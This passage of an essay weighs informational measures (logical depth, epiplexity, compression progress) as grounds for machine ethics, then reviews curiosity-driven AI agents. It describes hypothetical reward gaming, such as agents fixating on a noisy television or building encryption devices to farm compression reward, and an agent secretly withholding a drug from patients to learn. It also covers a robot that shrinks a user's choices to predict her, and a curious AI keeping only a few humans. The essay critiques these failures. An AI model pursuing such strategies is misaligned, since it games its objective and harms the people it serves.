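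The two approaches differ in how they treat risk. Designers usually train machines to get a high reward on average, and a rare disaster barely lowers that average unless its penalty is very large. Under the rule that one bad case makes an action evil, even a rare and trivial failure condemns the action. A designer could combine the approaches by forbidding a short list of disasters outright and using averages for everything else, but she would still have to choose which disasters to list.

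Writing an ordering down lets other people inspect it before anybody switches the machine on. They might notice that it treats a wrong dose of 500 milligrams the same as a wrong dose of 6, and insist on a change. They can also test whether the machine does what the ordering requires. But an entropy structure contains only the values people put into it. The newspaper and the censor could each commission a robot from the same engineers, who could prove that neither robot ever increases entropy as its client defines it.

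## Telling meaningful structure from noise

An entropy structure ranks states in whatever order people have chosen. Vidal and Delahaye hoped to avoid that choice by measuring structure itself mathematically, without reference to humans. Such a measure must at least score a novel higher than the same number of random letters, which counting bits does not do.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops:

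K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. Unlike Shannon entropy, K(x) applies to a single string and needs no probabilities. Changing the computer changes K(x) by at most a constant, because any general-purpose computer can run a program that imitates another. For a string of a few dozen bits, the constant can affect K(x) more than the string does, but for a book or a genome it makes little difference.

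Random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity because they have no pattern that a program could use. The shortest program for such a string contains a copy of it and an instruction to print it. Nearly all strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ self-contained programs that are ten or more bits shorter, so no more than about one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. A million coin tosses therefore have a complexity of about a million bits. A novel that takes up a million bits has a much lower complexity, because its spelling, grammar and recurring names follow patterns.

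In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett makes a similar point about DNA. Part of the information in a genome records what he calls "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as easily have been different. The number of bits therefore shows how much of the genome the need to survive did not determine, rather than how well organised the animal is.

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, call the information in a series of coin tosses "totally useless", because a program that needs a random string would work equally well with another one. That is true of the toss that decides who kicks off a football match, but not of a random string that somebody has already used as a password. The password is worth keeping because of what it opens, which measuring the string cannot reveal.

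### Logical depth

Bennett proposed measuring the time a program takes to run instead of its length. In his simplest definition, the logical depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. The shortest program represents the most plausible explanation of the string's origin. Delahaye and Vidal imagine a walker in a forest who finds a million binary digits of pi carved into a tree trunk. Random scratches would match those digits with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the likely origin is something that calculated pi, which a short program can do. The running time of that program indicates how much computation it took to produce the digits.

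The two measures treat three strings of a million binary digits as follows.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very low: a one-line loop prints them | Low: the loop is fast |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Low: the program prints a stored copy |
| Digits of pi | Very low: a short program calculates them | Higher: the program has to do the arithmetic |

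Pi ranks above both repetition and noise in depth, as Vidal and Delahaye want from a measure of organised complexity. But the entry for pi is less certain than the others. Bennett says nobody has proved such digits deep, since a short and fast program for them might exist. A laptop with a good algorithm can produce a million binary digits of pi in under a second, so pi is a modest example of depth at best.

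Pi also shows why the simplest definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, does not work. Suppose the shortest program for the digits has 1,000 bits and runs for an hour, while a faster program has 1,200 bits and runs for a second. The depth is then an hour. In a slightly different programming language, the faster program might be the shorter one, and the depth of the same digits would drop to a second. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's early definitions and his worry about this instability.

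Bennett's remedy was to add a tolerance, called the significance level. The depth of a string at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that produces it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The digits of pi in the example have a depth of an hour with a tolerance of 100 bits and a second with a tolerance of 300 bits. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts that Bennett was still dissatisfied because this version doesn't account for how many programs of the same length produce the string.

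A later version counts them all. Imagine a monkey typing random programs on a keyboard with two keys. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer outputs x and halts, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

If b is 10, fast programs account for less than 1/1,024 of the monkey's chance of producing x. Bennett compares this to a statistical test. Someone who finds x can reject the idea that it arose in fewer than t steps as confidently as they could bet against a coin landing tails ten times in a row.

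The tolerance makes depth more stable, but somebody still has to choose it. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a series of strings for which one extra bit of tolerance changes the depth by an amount that grows faster along the series than any function a computer can calculate. These are extreme cases, and the depth of novels or forests may be less sensitive to the tolerance. But two machines with slightly different tolerances could assign very different depths to such a string, and there would be no mathematical reason to prefer either result.

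### Why Vidal and Delahaye value depth

Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives from the value of organised complexity: agents should preserve it, add to it, and support whatever preserves and adds to it. A composer adds to organised complexity by writing a piece of music. Recording the piece makes it less likely to disappear, founding a music library protects the recording, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries protects it more indirectly.

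They choose depth mainly because it measures how hard an object would be to rebuild. They rely on Bennett's slow growth law, under which a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria, because the change releases energy, but this does not happen because bacteria are deep and the nutrient is not. If somebody adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria, but most of their depth came from the first cell.

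The law explains why destruction often matters more than it seems to at the time. A fire can destroy in an afternoon what took centuries to produce, and nobody can rebuild it quickly without a copy. That is a good reason to be careful with deep objects that anybody might want, but it does not show that people should want them, since a large ball of a million knotted shoelaces would also be slow to rebuild.

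Vidal and Delahaye write that rich structures required a great deal of computation, "and this is why we must protect them". This makes past work a source of value in itself. People sometimes value a cathedral for the work it took, but they also admire what the work achieved. If two builders put equal effort into their bridges and one bridge collapses, the effort alone gives nobody a reason to preserve the rubble.

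Delahaye and Vidal conclude that a living body and a dead one have almost the same depth at the moment of death, because the dead person has had the same complex history. Yet they condemn murder as the destruction of organised complexity. The loss must then lie in the decay that follows, or in what the victim would have gone on to create. Embalming would prevent much of the decay, and the loss of future creations is smaller for somebody who was about to die anyway or who would have created little.

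### Estimating a quantity nobody can compute

No program can calculate logical depth for every string, because it would have to determine which other programs eventually stop. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett says that people can prove an object is deep, with very large effort, but can never prove that one is shallow. A machine designed to delete only shallow files could therefore never confirm that a file was shallow.

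The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends the use of such quantities in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*. Even if nobody can calculate K(x) for most strings, its definition turns vague ideas into theorems, such as that almost all strings have no pattern. This is a good defence of the concept, but a machine that has to choose between two particular archives must also be able to apply it, and Vidal and Delahaye accept that this would require approximations.

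The usual approximation is to compress a file and time its decompression. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes this method and also uses an alternative to ordinary compression. Delahaye and Vidal report that researchers have used such estimates to classify images, and that the estimates agreed with traditional methods on animal behaviour. So the estimates detect real differences between patterns, but nobody has shown that they measure what the patterns are worth.

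Ordinary compression also fails on Vidal and Delahaye's own example. A program such as zip exploits repeated passages and unusually frequent symbols. The digits of pi have neither, so zip stores them almost unchanged and restores them almost at once. By this estimate, they are as shallow as coin tosses. Decompression time also depends on the program and computer, so a machine that pursued a high score could look for files that its software is slow to unpack.

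*Feasible Depth* redefines depth for weaker kinds of computer. One version uses machines with a fixed, finite memory, and another limits the running time. In both versions, repetitive and random sequences are still shallow, and a slow growth law holds. But the definitions apply to infinite sequences, so they are more useful for proving theorems than for measuring the depth of a rainforest.

In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, Zenil (2018), who has worked on estimating depth, gives a sympathetic critique of depth as a basis for ethics. He thinks it can explain why people build museums and hoard things, but he finds that it gives little guidance on whether to donate to charity or whether to torture an animal. Killing a neighbour, he says, might raise or lower the world's depth. He adds that defenders can answer almost any counterexample by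 saying that depth will increase later in some unforeseeable way. In his comparison of ethical frameworks, he rates "maximise depth" as weak guidance and "minimise pain" as strong.

### A deep file that nobody wants

Better estimates would not remove every difficulty, because even the exact quantity can be high for something worthless. One example is a hash function, a short procedure that turns any input into a random-looking string. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 256 bits.

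Suppose a computer applies SHA-256 to the number zero, then to each new result, for four trillion rounds. It saves every billionth result in a file, which ends up with 4,000 results, or about a million bits. At ten million rounds a second, this takes between four and five days.

A short program describes the whole procedure, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is low. If the calculation has no shortcut, every program of about that length must run for days, which makes the file deep. Allowing slightly longer programs hardly changes this, because storing one of the results in the program adds 256 bits and avoids only one four-thousandth of the work. The file needs to be long because a program could print a single result directly, and that program would probably be shorter than the instructions for SHA-256.

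The example assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved. But Bennett makes a similar assumption, that strong pseudorandom functions exist, when he argues that physical processes can produce deep objects efficiently.

Delahaye and Vidal discuss the objection that a slow program might have a trivial output. They reply that a program could spend years before printing a thousand zeros, but the zeros would still be shallow, because another short program prints them immediately. They conclude that deep objects cannot be trivial. Their reply is right about the zeros but doesn't apply to the hash file, which no short program can produce quickly and which hardly anybody would mind losing. Their other imperatives don't exclude the file either, since each saved result helps to produce the next one and so supports further depth.

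Vidal and Delahaye come close to this example when they praise Bitcoin. Its ledger, the blockchain, records payments in blocks. To add a block, computers called miners try one number after another until the hash of the block falls below a set limit. The successful number is easy to check but very hard to find, so a forger would have to repeat an enormous search. Vidal and Delahaye say this gives the ledger great logical depth, and they offer it as a concrete link between depth and intrinsic value.

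The ledger is valuable to people who want a record of payments that nobody can forge. If miners did the same work on a chain of blocks with no payments in them, the chain would have about as much depth from mining, but nobody would have a use for it. The difference in value comes from the payments and the people who rely on them. Zenil draws a similar conclusion from mining, which he says increases the depth of the world "without any evident benefit" while using up natural resources.

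### A valuable file that looks like noise

Encryption causes the opposite problem. Suppose a library encrypts the only copy of its archive with a 256-bit key. If the encryption is good, no feasible test can distinguish the result from random bits. Zip cannot shrink it, so the archive's estimated depth is close to zero, and a machine that relied on the estimate might delete it to free up space.

In principle, the encrypted archive is still nearly as deep as the original, because anyone with the 256-bit key can quickly recover the original. The exact measure is therefore right about the archive but wrong about the hash file. Zip can't find structure in either file, so the practical estimate is right only about the hash file.

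One form of encryption defeats even the exact measure. Bennett describes a deep string x and a random string r of the same length. Combining them digit by digit, with a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, gives a new string y. Separately, r and y are each random and so almost certainly shallow, but together they are deep because combining them the same way restores x.

If the library kept r in one city and y in another, a machine that scored each file separately would find two worthless strings, but deleting either one would destroy the archive. The machine could avoid the mistake by scoring the pair, but it would need to know that the two files belong together, and it could not learn this by examining either one alone. Vidal and Delahaye might reply that an agent should consider the world as a whole. That is correct in theory, but the agent would have to compare each file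 with every other file in existence before deleting anything.

### Solis's objection

Solis rejects depth for a different reason. He argues that Vidal and Delahaye count things as complex that specialists in complexity would not. By the criteria he takes from those specialists, a complex system

- has many interacting parts and no central control,
- changes over time and needs a flow of energy,
- is neither too ordered nor too random,
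- behaves in ways that nobody would predict from its parts,
- organises and regulates itself, and
- responds to a given input in ways that are hard to predict.

Most specialists also require a complex system to adapt to its surroundings, or treat adaptive systems as a separate class. An ant colony meets all these conditions. Neither a Beethoven symphony nor a microprocessor organises itself or consists of independent agents. Solis allows that an improvising jazz band might qualify.

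He adds a test in which an alien who knows nothing about human culture looks at the object. The alien would see a painting by Raphael as "a canvas with pigment". He thinks the painting can count as deep only if its depth includes the painter's, which would make every artefact deeper than its maker. Vidal and Delahaye recognise part of this problem. They ask whether a human being's history should start at birth, with the parents, or at the origin of life, but do not settle on an answer.

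The criteria exclude the hash file, which just sits on a disk, but they are a weaker objection to depth than they appear. Bennett deliberately chose to measure structure rather than behaviour because he wanted to count dead bodies, books and fossils as complex. A symphony is not a complex system in Solis's sense, but that does not show that it lacks rich structure, or that only complex systems have intrinsic value. The alien might also notice more than Solis expects. A chip with billions of precisely arranged transistors would look very different from a pebble, even to someone who did not know what it was for.

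Solis explains the value of artefacts by distinguishing three kinds of information. Syntactical information is how things relate to one another, such as the atoms in a molecule or the words in a sentence. Semantic information has a meaning or purpose for some agent, which can be as simple as a bacterium that swims towards food. Surprise measures how improbable something is. If birdwatchers rediscovered the ivory-billed woodpecker, the bird would have all three kinds because it is a complex organism that means a lot to them and that nobody expected to see again.

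This gives better answers about artefacts than depth does. An encrypted archive has meaning for the people who hold the key, while an empty chain of blocks has meaning for nobody. Solis lets agents determine what artefacts are worth, and says that perhaps no equation will ever measure the meaning in *Moby-Dick*. Vidal and Delahaye wanted to avoid relying on meaning in this way, but find it hard to do so consistently. A plain white canvas has almost no structure, so they suggest that the depth of minimalist art may lie in the new relations it creates between the work and the world, which an art historian might find but a zip program cannot.

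### Broken glass and mixed coffee

Bennett considered measuring an object's organisation by how much information its distant parts share. Cells from opposite ends of an animal share a great deal, because they contain the same genome. But so do the fragments of a piece of glass pulverised with a hammer, because each broken surface matches another somewhere in the powder. By this measure, the boy who breaks windscreens in Floridi's dump is creating structure. Bennett rejected the measure because trivial processes can increase it so quickly.

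Another approach is to describe an object's regularities and ignore its random details. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd call the length of such a description effective complexity. A million coin tosses score low, because "a million random bits" describes everything regular about them. A hash file also scores low, because a short rule generates it. It is hard to decide which details are random. A linguist might treat the misprints in an early edition of Shakespeare as noise, while a historian of printing might be most interested in them.

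In 2014, Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tested a related idea in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. They simulated a layer of cream on a cup of coffee, using a grid in which neighbouring particles of coffee and cream swap places at random. To measure complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging over small blocks of the grid, then compressed the result. The compressed file was small when the cup had two plain layers, grew as the boundary between them became irregular, and shrank again once the liquids had mixed. When the particles instead moved independently of one another, the complexity never became large.

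This matches what most people would say, that the cup is most interesting halfway through, even though its entropy keeps rising. But the result depends on the amount of blurring. Without any, the mixed cup looks like noise and produces the largest file. If the blocks used for blurring are as big as the cup, every stage is a single shade of brown. The researchers chose blocks that suit what people notice about coffee, much as somebody has to decide which arrangements of a bedroom are tidy.

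### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Recent work on machine learning makes the observer part of the definition. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider all the programs that can model some data X within a time limit T, and pick the program P* that minimises

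|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The term |P| is the length of the program, which contains the patterns found in the data. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify what the program doesn't predict. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the average number of bits still needed with P* is the data's time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness.

This solves the problem of the hash file. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with a realistic time limit, the output of a strong pseudorandom generator is almost entirely random and has almost no structure. The hash file should be similar. An observer with less than four days would see noise, and one with more time would find a single short program, so the epiplexity is low in both cases.

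Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and recording how their prediction errors fall. A long, steady fall means the network is absorbing a lot of structure. They tested this on cellular automata, simple grid programs in which each cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. A network learned the rule with periodic behaviour almost at once and made no progress on the chaotic one. On a rule whose patterns move and collide, it kept improving for a long time, and the epiplexity was high. Among the natural data they compared, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail.

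Finzi and colleagues offer epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, not as a theory of ethics. The score depends on the learner, which is an advantage for their purpose but would be a serious problem for a theory of intrinsic value, as one of their experiments shows. They trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave a higher epiplexity, because the network had to work out how the game had reached it. That network was also better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. The order matters to a learner, but putting the final position first does not make the record of a game more deserving of protection.

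More computing power can also make structure disappear. With the rule whose patterns collide, a limited network had to learn a catalogue of patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, a different kind of network did better by simulating the rule step by step. That takes a much shorter program, so the epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated markets. If somebody gives the learner the code that generated the data, the epiplexity can collapse. If epiplexity were moral worth, publishing a program's source code could make its output less worthy of protection, even though the output stayed the same.

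The encrypted archive also has a different score for each observer. It has a lot of structure for a librarian with the key and none for a machine without it. These scores sensibly describe what each can learn, but a machine that went by its own score would still delete the archive. Even when every observer agrees about the structure, Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not indicate whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. A note of a patient's blood group takes three bits, since there are eight common groups, and has almost no structure, but in an emergency it can matter more than a library of chess games.

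### Adding relevance to the measure

An obvious response is to count only information that matters to somebody. A proposal of this kind comes from yun dong (2025), in *Information and Ethical Value*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It gives the value of an entity X to a system S as

IV(X→S) = I(X|S) × e(X→S)

I(X|S) is the unique information in X, meaning what S could not already predict. The coefficient e, from 0 to 1, measures how well that information fits the system's goals. A million coin tosses contain a million bits of unique information, but if they serve no goal, e is 0 and so is their value. The hash file has a value of 0 for the same reason.

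The formula still gives odd results, because e cannot exceed 1. The blood group note contains three bits, so its value cannot exceed 3, even if a life depends on it. A forgettable novel with a million bits of unique information and an e of 0.001 has a value of 1,000. To rank the note above the novel, the designer would have to let e rise far above 1, and then the number of bits would hardly affect the ranking.

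yun dong hopes that separating the amount of information from its usefulness will make ethics more scientific. But human judgement affects the amount as well. The post suggests that an AI model could estimate unique information by compressing a text as far as possible, so long as it can regenerate something "similar in meaning and effect". Somebody has to decide what counts as similar. A summary of a contract might do for a journalist and be useless to a lawyer.

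A designer who measures structure without reference to anybody's goals may build a machine that protects hash files and empty blockchains. If she includes goals, she has to decide whose goals count and how much, which is what she wanted the theory to tell her. The censor and the readers of the banned newspaper, for example, would choose very different values of e for an encrypted archive of its back issues.

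## Artificial agents with informational goals: experiments and proposals

A score that changes with the observer is awkward for a theory of moral worth, but it suits a machine that has to learn. Since about 1990, researchers have given artificial agents informational goals, meaning rewards for surprise, changed beliefs or better compression. Most of these researchers wanted the agents to explore and had no moral theory in mind. Their work is useful to a moral theorist because it shows how a machine behaves when more information means a higher score. However, these agents earn reward for what happens in their own models, whereas Floridi, like Vidal and Delahaye, values structure in the world whether or not anybody learns from it.

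### The maze with a television in it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some results of its actions, such as a rising score in a video game. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the score and rewarded their agents only for failing to predict what would happen next.

At each step the agent sees the screen and acts, while a neural network predicts a simplified description of the next screen. The size of the network's error is the reward. It stands for the surprise of the outcome:

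reward = −log p(next view | current view, action)

The agent gets a large reward for an outcome to which the network gave a low probability. As the network keeps learning, familiar places stop producing reward, so the agent has to go somewhere new to get more.

The researchers tried this in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game's score, yet their scores rose in many games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version outscored an agent that acted at random. Another agent, which trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once, discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other kept the ball in play for so long that the software running the game broke down. The agents also learned to avoid dying, though only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

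Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents do well partly because designers arrange games so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, seeking novelty doesn't seem to lead to progress, and a curious agent could do worse than one that acts at random.

The researchers did not see the fault they expected in any of these games, so they built an environment where it could appear. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stay still. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward did not reach the goal in any trial, while agents that also had the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action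 that switched to a random channel.

An agent cannot learn to predict a random channel. If there were 16 equally likely channels, each press would yield log₂ 16, or 4 bits of surprise, however often the agent had pressed before. Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning", although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Their curves generally average only three runs, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

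The effect doesn't require true randomness. A weak predictor, or one that sees only part of its surroundings, will keep making errors even in a perfectly regular world. To an agent that can't see the cards, a dealer following a fixed order is as unpredictable as a noisy television.

These were small agents by today's standards, and several remedies now exist. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, still use the television to explain what is wrong with rewarding prediction error. The remedies they review are all based on the idea that an agent should no longer be rewarded for an object once it can learn nothing more from it. They are more worried about a later difficulty, which is that a system that generates its own training material has to decide what is worth studying before it uses the computing power, but most measures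 of learning can be calculated only afterwards.

Training a second model to make that decision is hard too. What counts as interesting changes as the system learns, getting each correct answer may take a whole round of training, and it is difficult to tell which examples in a large batch helped. Another method uses a language model to judge which tasks look worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they doubt it will keep working for machines that learn very differently from people. The language model learned what counts as interesting from human writing, so this method brings back the human judgement that an informational measure was supposed to replace.

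### Rewarding a change in beliefs

In 2013, the computer scientists Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical repair. Their agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what kind of environment it is in, and revises those probabilities after every observation. Its goal is to make the expected revision as large as possible. For a single observation o, the size of the revision is

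gain = Σ P(h | o) log₂ [P(h | o) / P(h)]

where P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation, P(h | o) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

A small example shows why this solves the television problem. An agent can watch a screen that shows black or white at random, or toss a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It already knows the screen is random, so it learns nothing by watching. The coin will land heads with probability ¾, so a toss is on average a little less surprising than the screen. But the agent learns about the coin from either result, because heads makes the two-headed hypothesis more likely and tails rules it out.

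| Choice | Expected surprise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Toss the coin | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

An agent that maximises surprise watches the screen forever, while one that maximises expected gain tosses the coin and has no reason to toss it again after seeing tails.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the general result that, in environments with randomness, noise distracts a surprise-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the goals of seeking surprise and identifying the environment coincide when none of the possible environments has any randomness, because every surprise then rules out some of them.

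The mathematics is sound, but it describes an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. Real agents have to approximate this ideal. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the computation needed to plan the best sequence of observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with a poor approximation might also mistake its own confusion for something it could learn, and return to watching random noise on a television.

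This repair stops the agent from seeking out noise, but its goal still leaves out everything except learning. If such an agent ran a hospital, it could learn a lot about a new drug by secretly withholding it from half the patients. Once it could predict how a patient would respond, her recovery would bring it no further reward. Her pain would matter to it only for what it revealed. The agent might treat her well because patients who trust their doctors give better information, but it would not have that reason if deception worked better.

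IE avoids this gap because Floridi's theory gives the patient some claim even if nobody can learn anything from her. An agent that seeks knowledge gives her no claim, because it values her only as a source of observations.

### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related goal. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he reasons that a short explanation of the past usually captures some regularity that will help to predict the future. An intelligent system with any goals at all should therefore try to compress the history of what it has sensed. The agent's reward is the progress it makes:

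reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

The count includes both the length of the agent's model and the data the model fails to explain. Otherwise the agent could cheat by storing all the data in the model.

The first thousand square numbers take up to 20 bits each to write out, so the full list needs about 20,000 bits. An agent that notices the pattern can replace the list with a rule a few hundred bits long, and its reward is the number of bits saved, which is more than 19,000. It gets no further reward for looking at the list again, and none for random digits, because no rule can shorten them.

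This account of curiosity is attractive because it explains why people lose interest in a puzzle they have solved and why static doesn't interest them. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article about goals that lead to unintended results, Schmidhuber went further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, saying that gains in compression would be the best and most moral goal for an AI. His examples of what the AI would do included science and art.

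### A million encrypted zeros

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the audience that such an AI could do much better than by doing science. It could build a device that chooses a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long run of zeros, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like coin tosses, and the AI needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the million digits with the key, the encryption program, and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the first round earns about 990,000 bits. The AI needs to store the program only once, so each later round adds little more than the new key to its storage and earns about 999,700 bits. An ordinary laptop could run a thousand rounds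 in a few minutes at most, and the AI would earn nearly a billion bits while learning only a thousand random keys.

The trick works even if the AI designed the device and knows that it contains only zeros, because the AI still cannot predict the encrypted digits. It depends on the AI's limited computing power. Even before the key appears, the encrypted digits could in principle be described in a few hundred bits plus the program, but finding that description without the key could mean searching through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of the digits therefore hardly changes when the key appears, but the shortest description that the AI can find becomes shorter, and Schmidhuber's reward has to be based on that description.

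An ideal agent of the kind Orseau and his colleagues describe would soon stop investigating the device. Once it was sure that the device picks keys at random and encrypts zeros, another key would not change its beliefs about how the environment works. Real machines can't search every key, so this gives their builders little reassurance.

A designer could forbid encryption, but Arbital predicts that the next-best option will often be something similar that the rule does not cover. For example, the device could shuffle a million cards by a secret procedure and then reveal the procedure, or run a random-number program and then reveal the starting number. The designer wants to rule out puzzles made only to be solved, but that would also rule out crosswords and many mathematics exercises.

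Herrmann and Schmidhuber's recent theory does not clearly escape the objection. They call an object most interesting when it makes possible a shorter description of what the system already knows. A 256-bit key that shortens the description of a million stored digits fits this definition extremely well. Their main result is about when to expect progress. As a computer gets more time to search, the shortest description it has found of some data gets shorter, and they prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. Tests on three very simple kinds of computer, including a grid of cells that follows a fixed rule and a programming language with only a handful of commands, agreed with this. The tests support a method for deciding when to stop searching, but they are not evidence about whether the progress is worth having.

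Yudkowsky's objection is a thought experiment, and an agent confined to Atari games cannot build the device. But according to Arbital, a fault of this kind may stay hidden during development, when the machine has few options, and appear when it has more. Burda and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their agents seemed to work well until a television was added to their environment.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argues more generally that a machine can affect things people value even if its goal omits them. He quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge and understanding along with pleasure, friendship, freedom, justice and many others. Similarly, the chess program Deep Blue had no goal concerning how many pieces stood on black squares, but its play constantly changed that number. Yudkowsky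 also compares an incomplete goal to a telephone number with one of its ten digits wrong, because getting most of the goal right may not secure most of the value.

The comparison is probably too strong for a machine of modest power. A recipe with one wrong quantity often produces an edible cake, and a research assistant whose only goal was compression might do good work for years. The comparison fits better as the machine gains ways to raise its score, because it can then most easily sacrifice the values its goal omits, which for an informational goal include nearly all of Frankena's list.

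### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk presented curiosity as a safety plan when he launched xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build an artificial general intelligence "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". He argued that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity, because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them. The blogger Scott Alexander rejected this as a plan for safe AI in a reply that month.

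Musk's idea has some merit. People are complicated, and as far as anyone knows they exist in only one place. An agent that can't be sure what it will want to study in a thousand years therefore has a reason not to destroy them, since it could never replace them.

But this gives the AI a reason to protect people only as far as its research requires. A biologist who finds frogs fascinating may still dissect them. Wars and epidemics are also interesting, often more so than a quiet town where everyone is content. A curious AI might need only a few thousand people to study, or only a detailed record of them, and it might find other uses for the planet's materials more interesting. Musk considers only whether humanity is more interesting than its absence, but the AI would compare humanity with everything else it could make or observe.

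His argument also treats interest as a fixed property of people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interest as a relation between an object and what a particular learner already knows. On their account, people would become less interesting to an AI as it got better at predicting them. The protection would therefore be weakest when the AI understood people best, and by then it might also be very powerful.

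The company has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and, to some extent, changed its emphasis. Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes his description of the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". SpaceXAI's page *Understand the Universe* describes engineers building AI that can help humanity understand the universe. It presents Grok, the company's chatbot, as designed "to maximize truth and objectivity".

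An AI that helps people understand things needs people with questions, while one with its own drive to find things out could carry on without them. Neither description specifies what xAI rewards in training, so Grok's behaviour doesn't test Musk's argument that a curious AI would keep humans safe, and no experiment yet supports that argument. Some countries blocked Grok after it produced sexualised fake images of women, which suggests weak safeguards and has no obvious connection with curiosity.

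### Agents that learn to predict one another

The goals described so far reward an agent for learning about anything. Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, proposes that agents should learn mainly about each other. He thinks any attempt to write down human values in full will fail, because facts about what people choose don't settle what is right, people's values conflict, and a list that suits the world now may not suit it later. He would rather design a process from which good values could develop.

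He calls this process syntropy, meaning the gradual reduction of uncertainty between agents as they come to understand one another. Let M₁ be the first agent's model of the second, and A₂ the second agent's behaviour. The remaining uncertainty is

ε = H(A₂ | M₁)

and syntropy succeeds when ε falls over time. In practice, each agent would have a network that predicts what the others will do next, and a researcher would watch whether the predictions improved. Spizzirri expects helpfulness to develop because agents that help each other are easier to predict and to work with.

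Friends usually understand each other better as time passes, and the measure reflects this, but it can also fall when one party restricts the other's choices. Suppose a household robot can't guess which of eight dishes a woman will choose for lunch, so its uncertainty is 3 bits. If it learns that she nearly always picks one of two, its uncertainty drops to about 1 bit. If it throws out everything except the soup, its uncertainty drops to zero. Making the measure mutual does not help her, because the robot serves soup every day and she can predict it perfectly too.

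Spizzirri recognises a related danger, that syntropy alone would not stop an agent from modelling people well in order to manipulate them. He therefore adds that agents should respond to moral reasons, in new situations as well as familiar ones. That requirement would probably save the woman's lunch, but it is a separate moral standard that the uncertainty formula does not supply.

He plans to test the framework in the video game Minecraft. Newly created agents would start without language or programmed values, and teacher agents would try to guide them. He would then check, among other things, whether the agents' values held up in unfamiliar situations and whether agents with different upbringings developed different values. The paper reports no results. The agents would start with hunger, pain and loneliness, which the designer chose. If they learned to care for one another, it would be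 hard to tell how much was due to syntropy and how much to those feelings.

### Entropy as a source of motivation

Syntropy rewards a fall in uncertainty. By contrast, Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that entropy drives living things. On his account, an organism tends towards as much variety in its states and actions as its structure allows, and this structure has the same role as the reward in an artificial agent.

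One of his examples is empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

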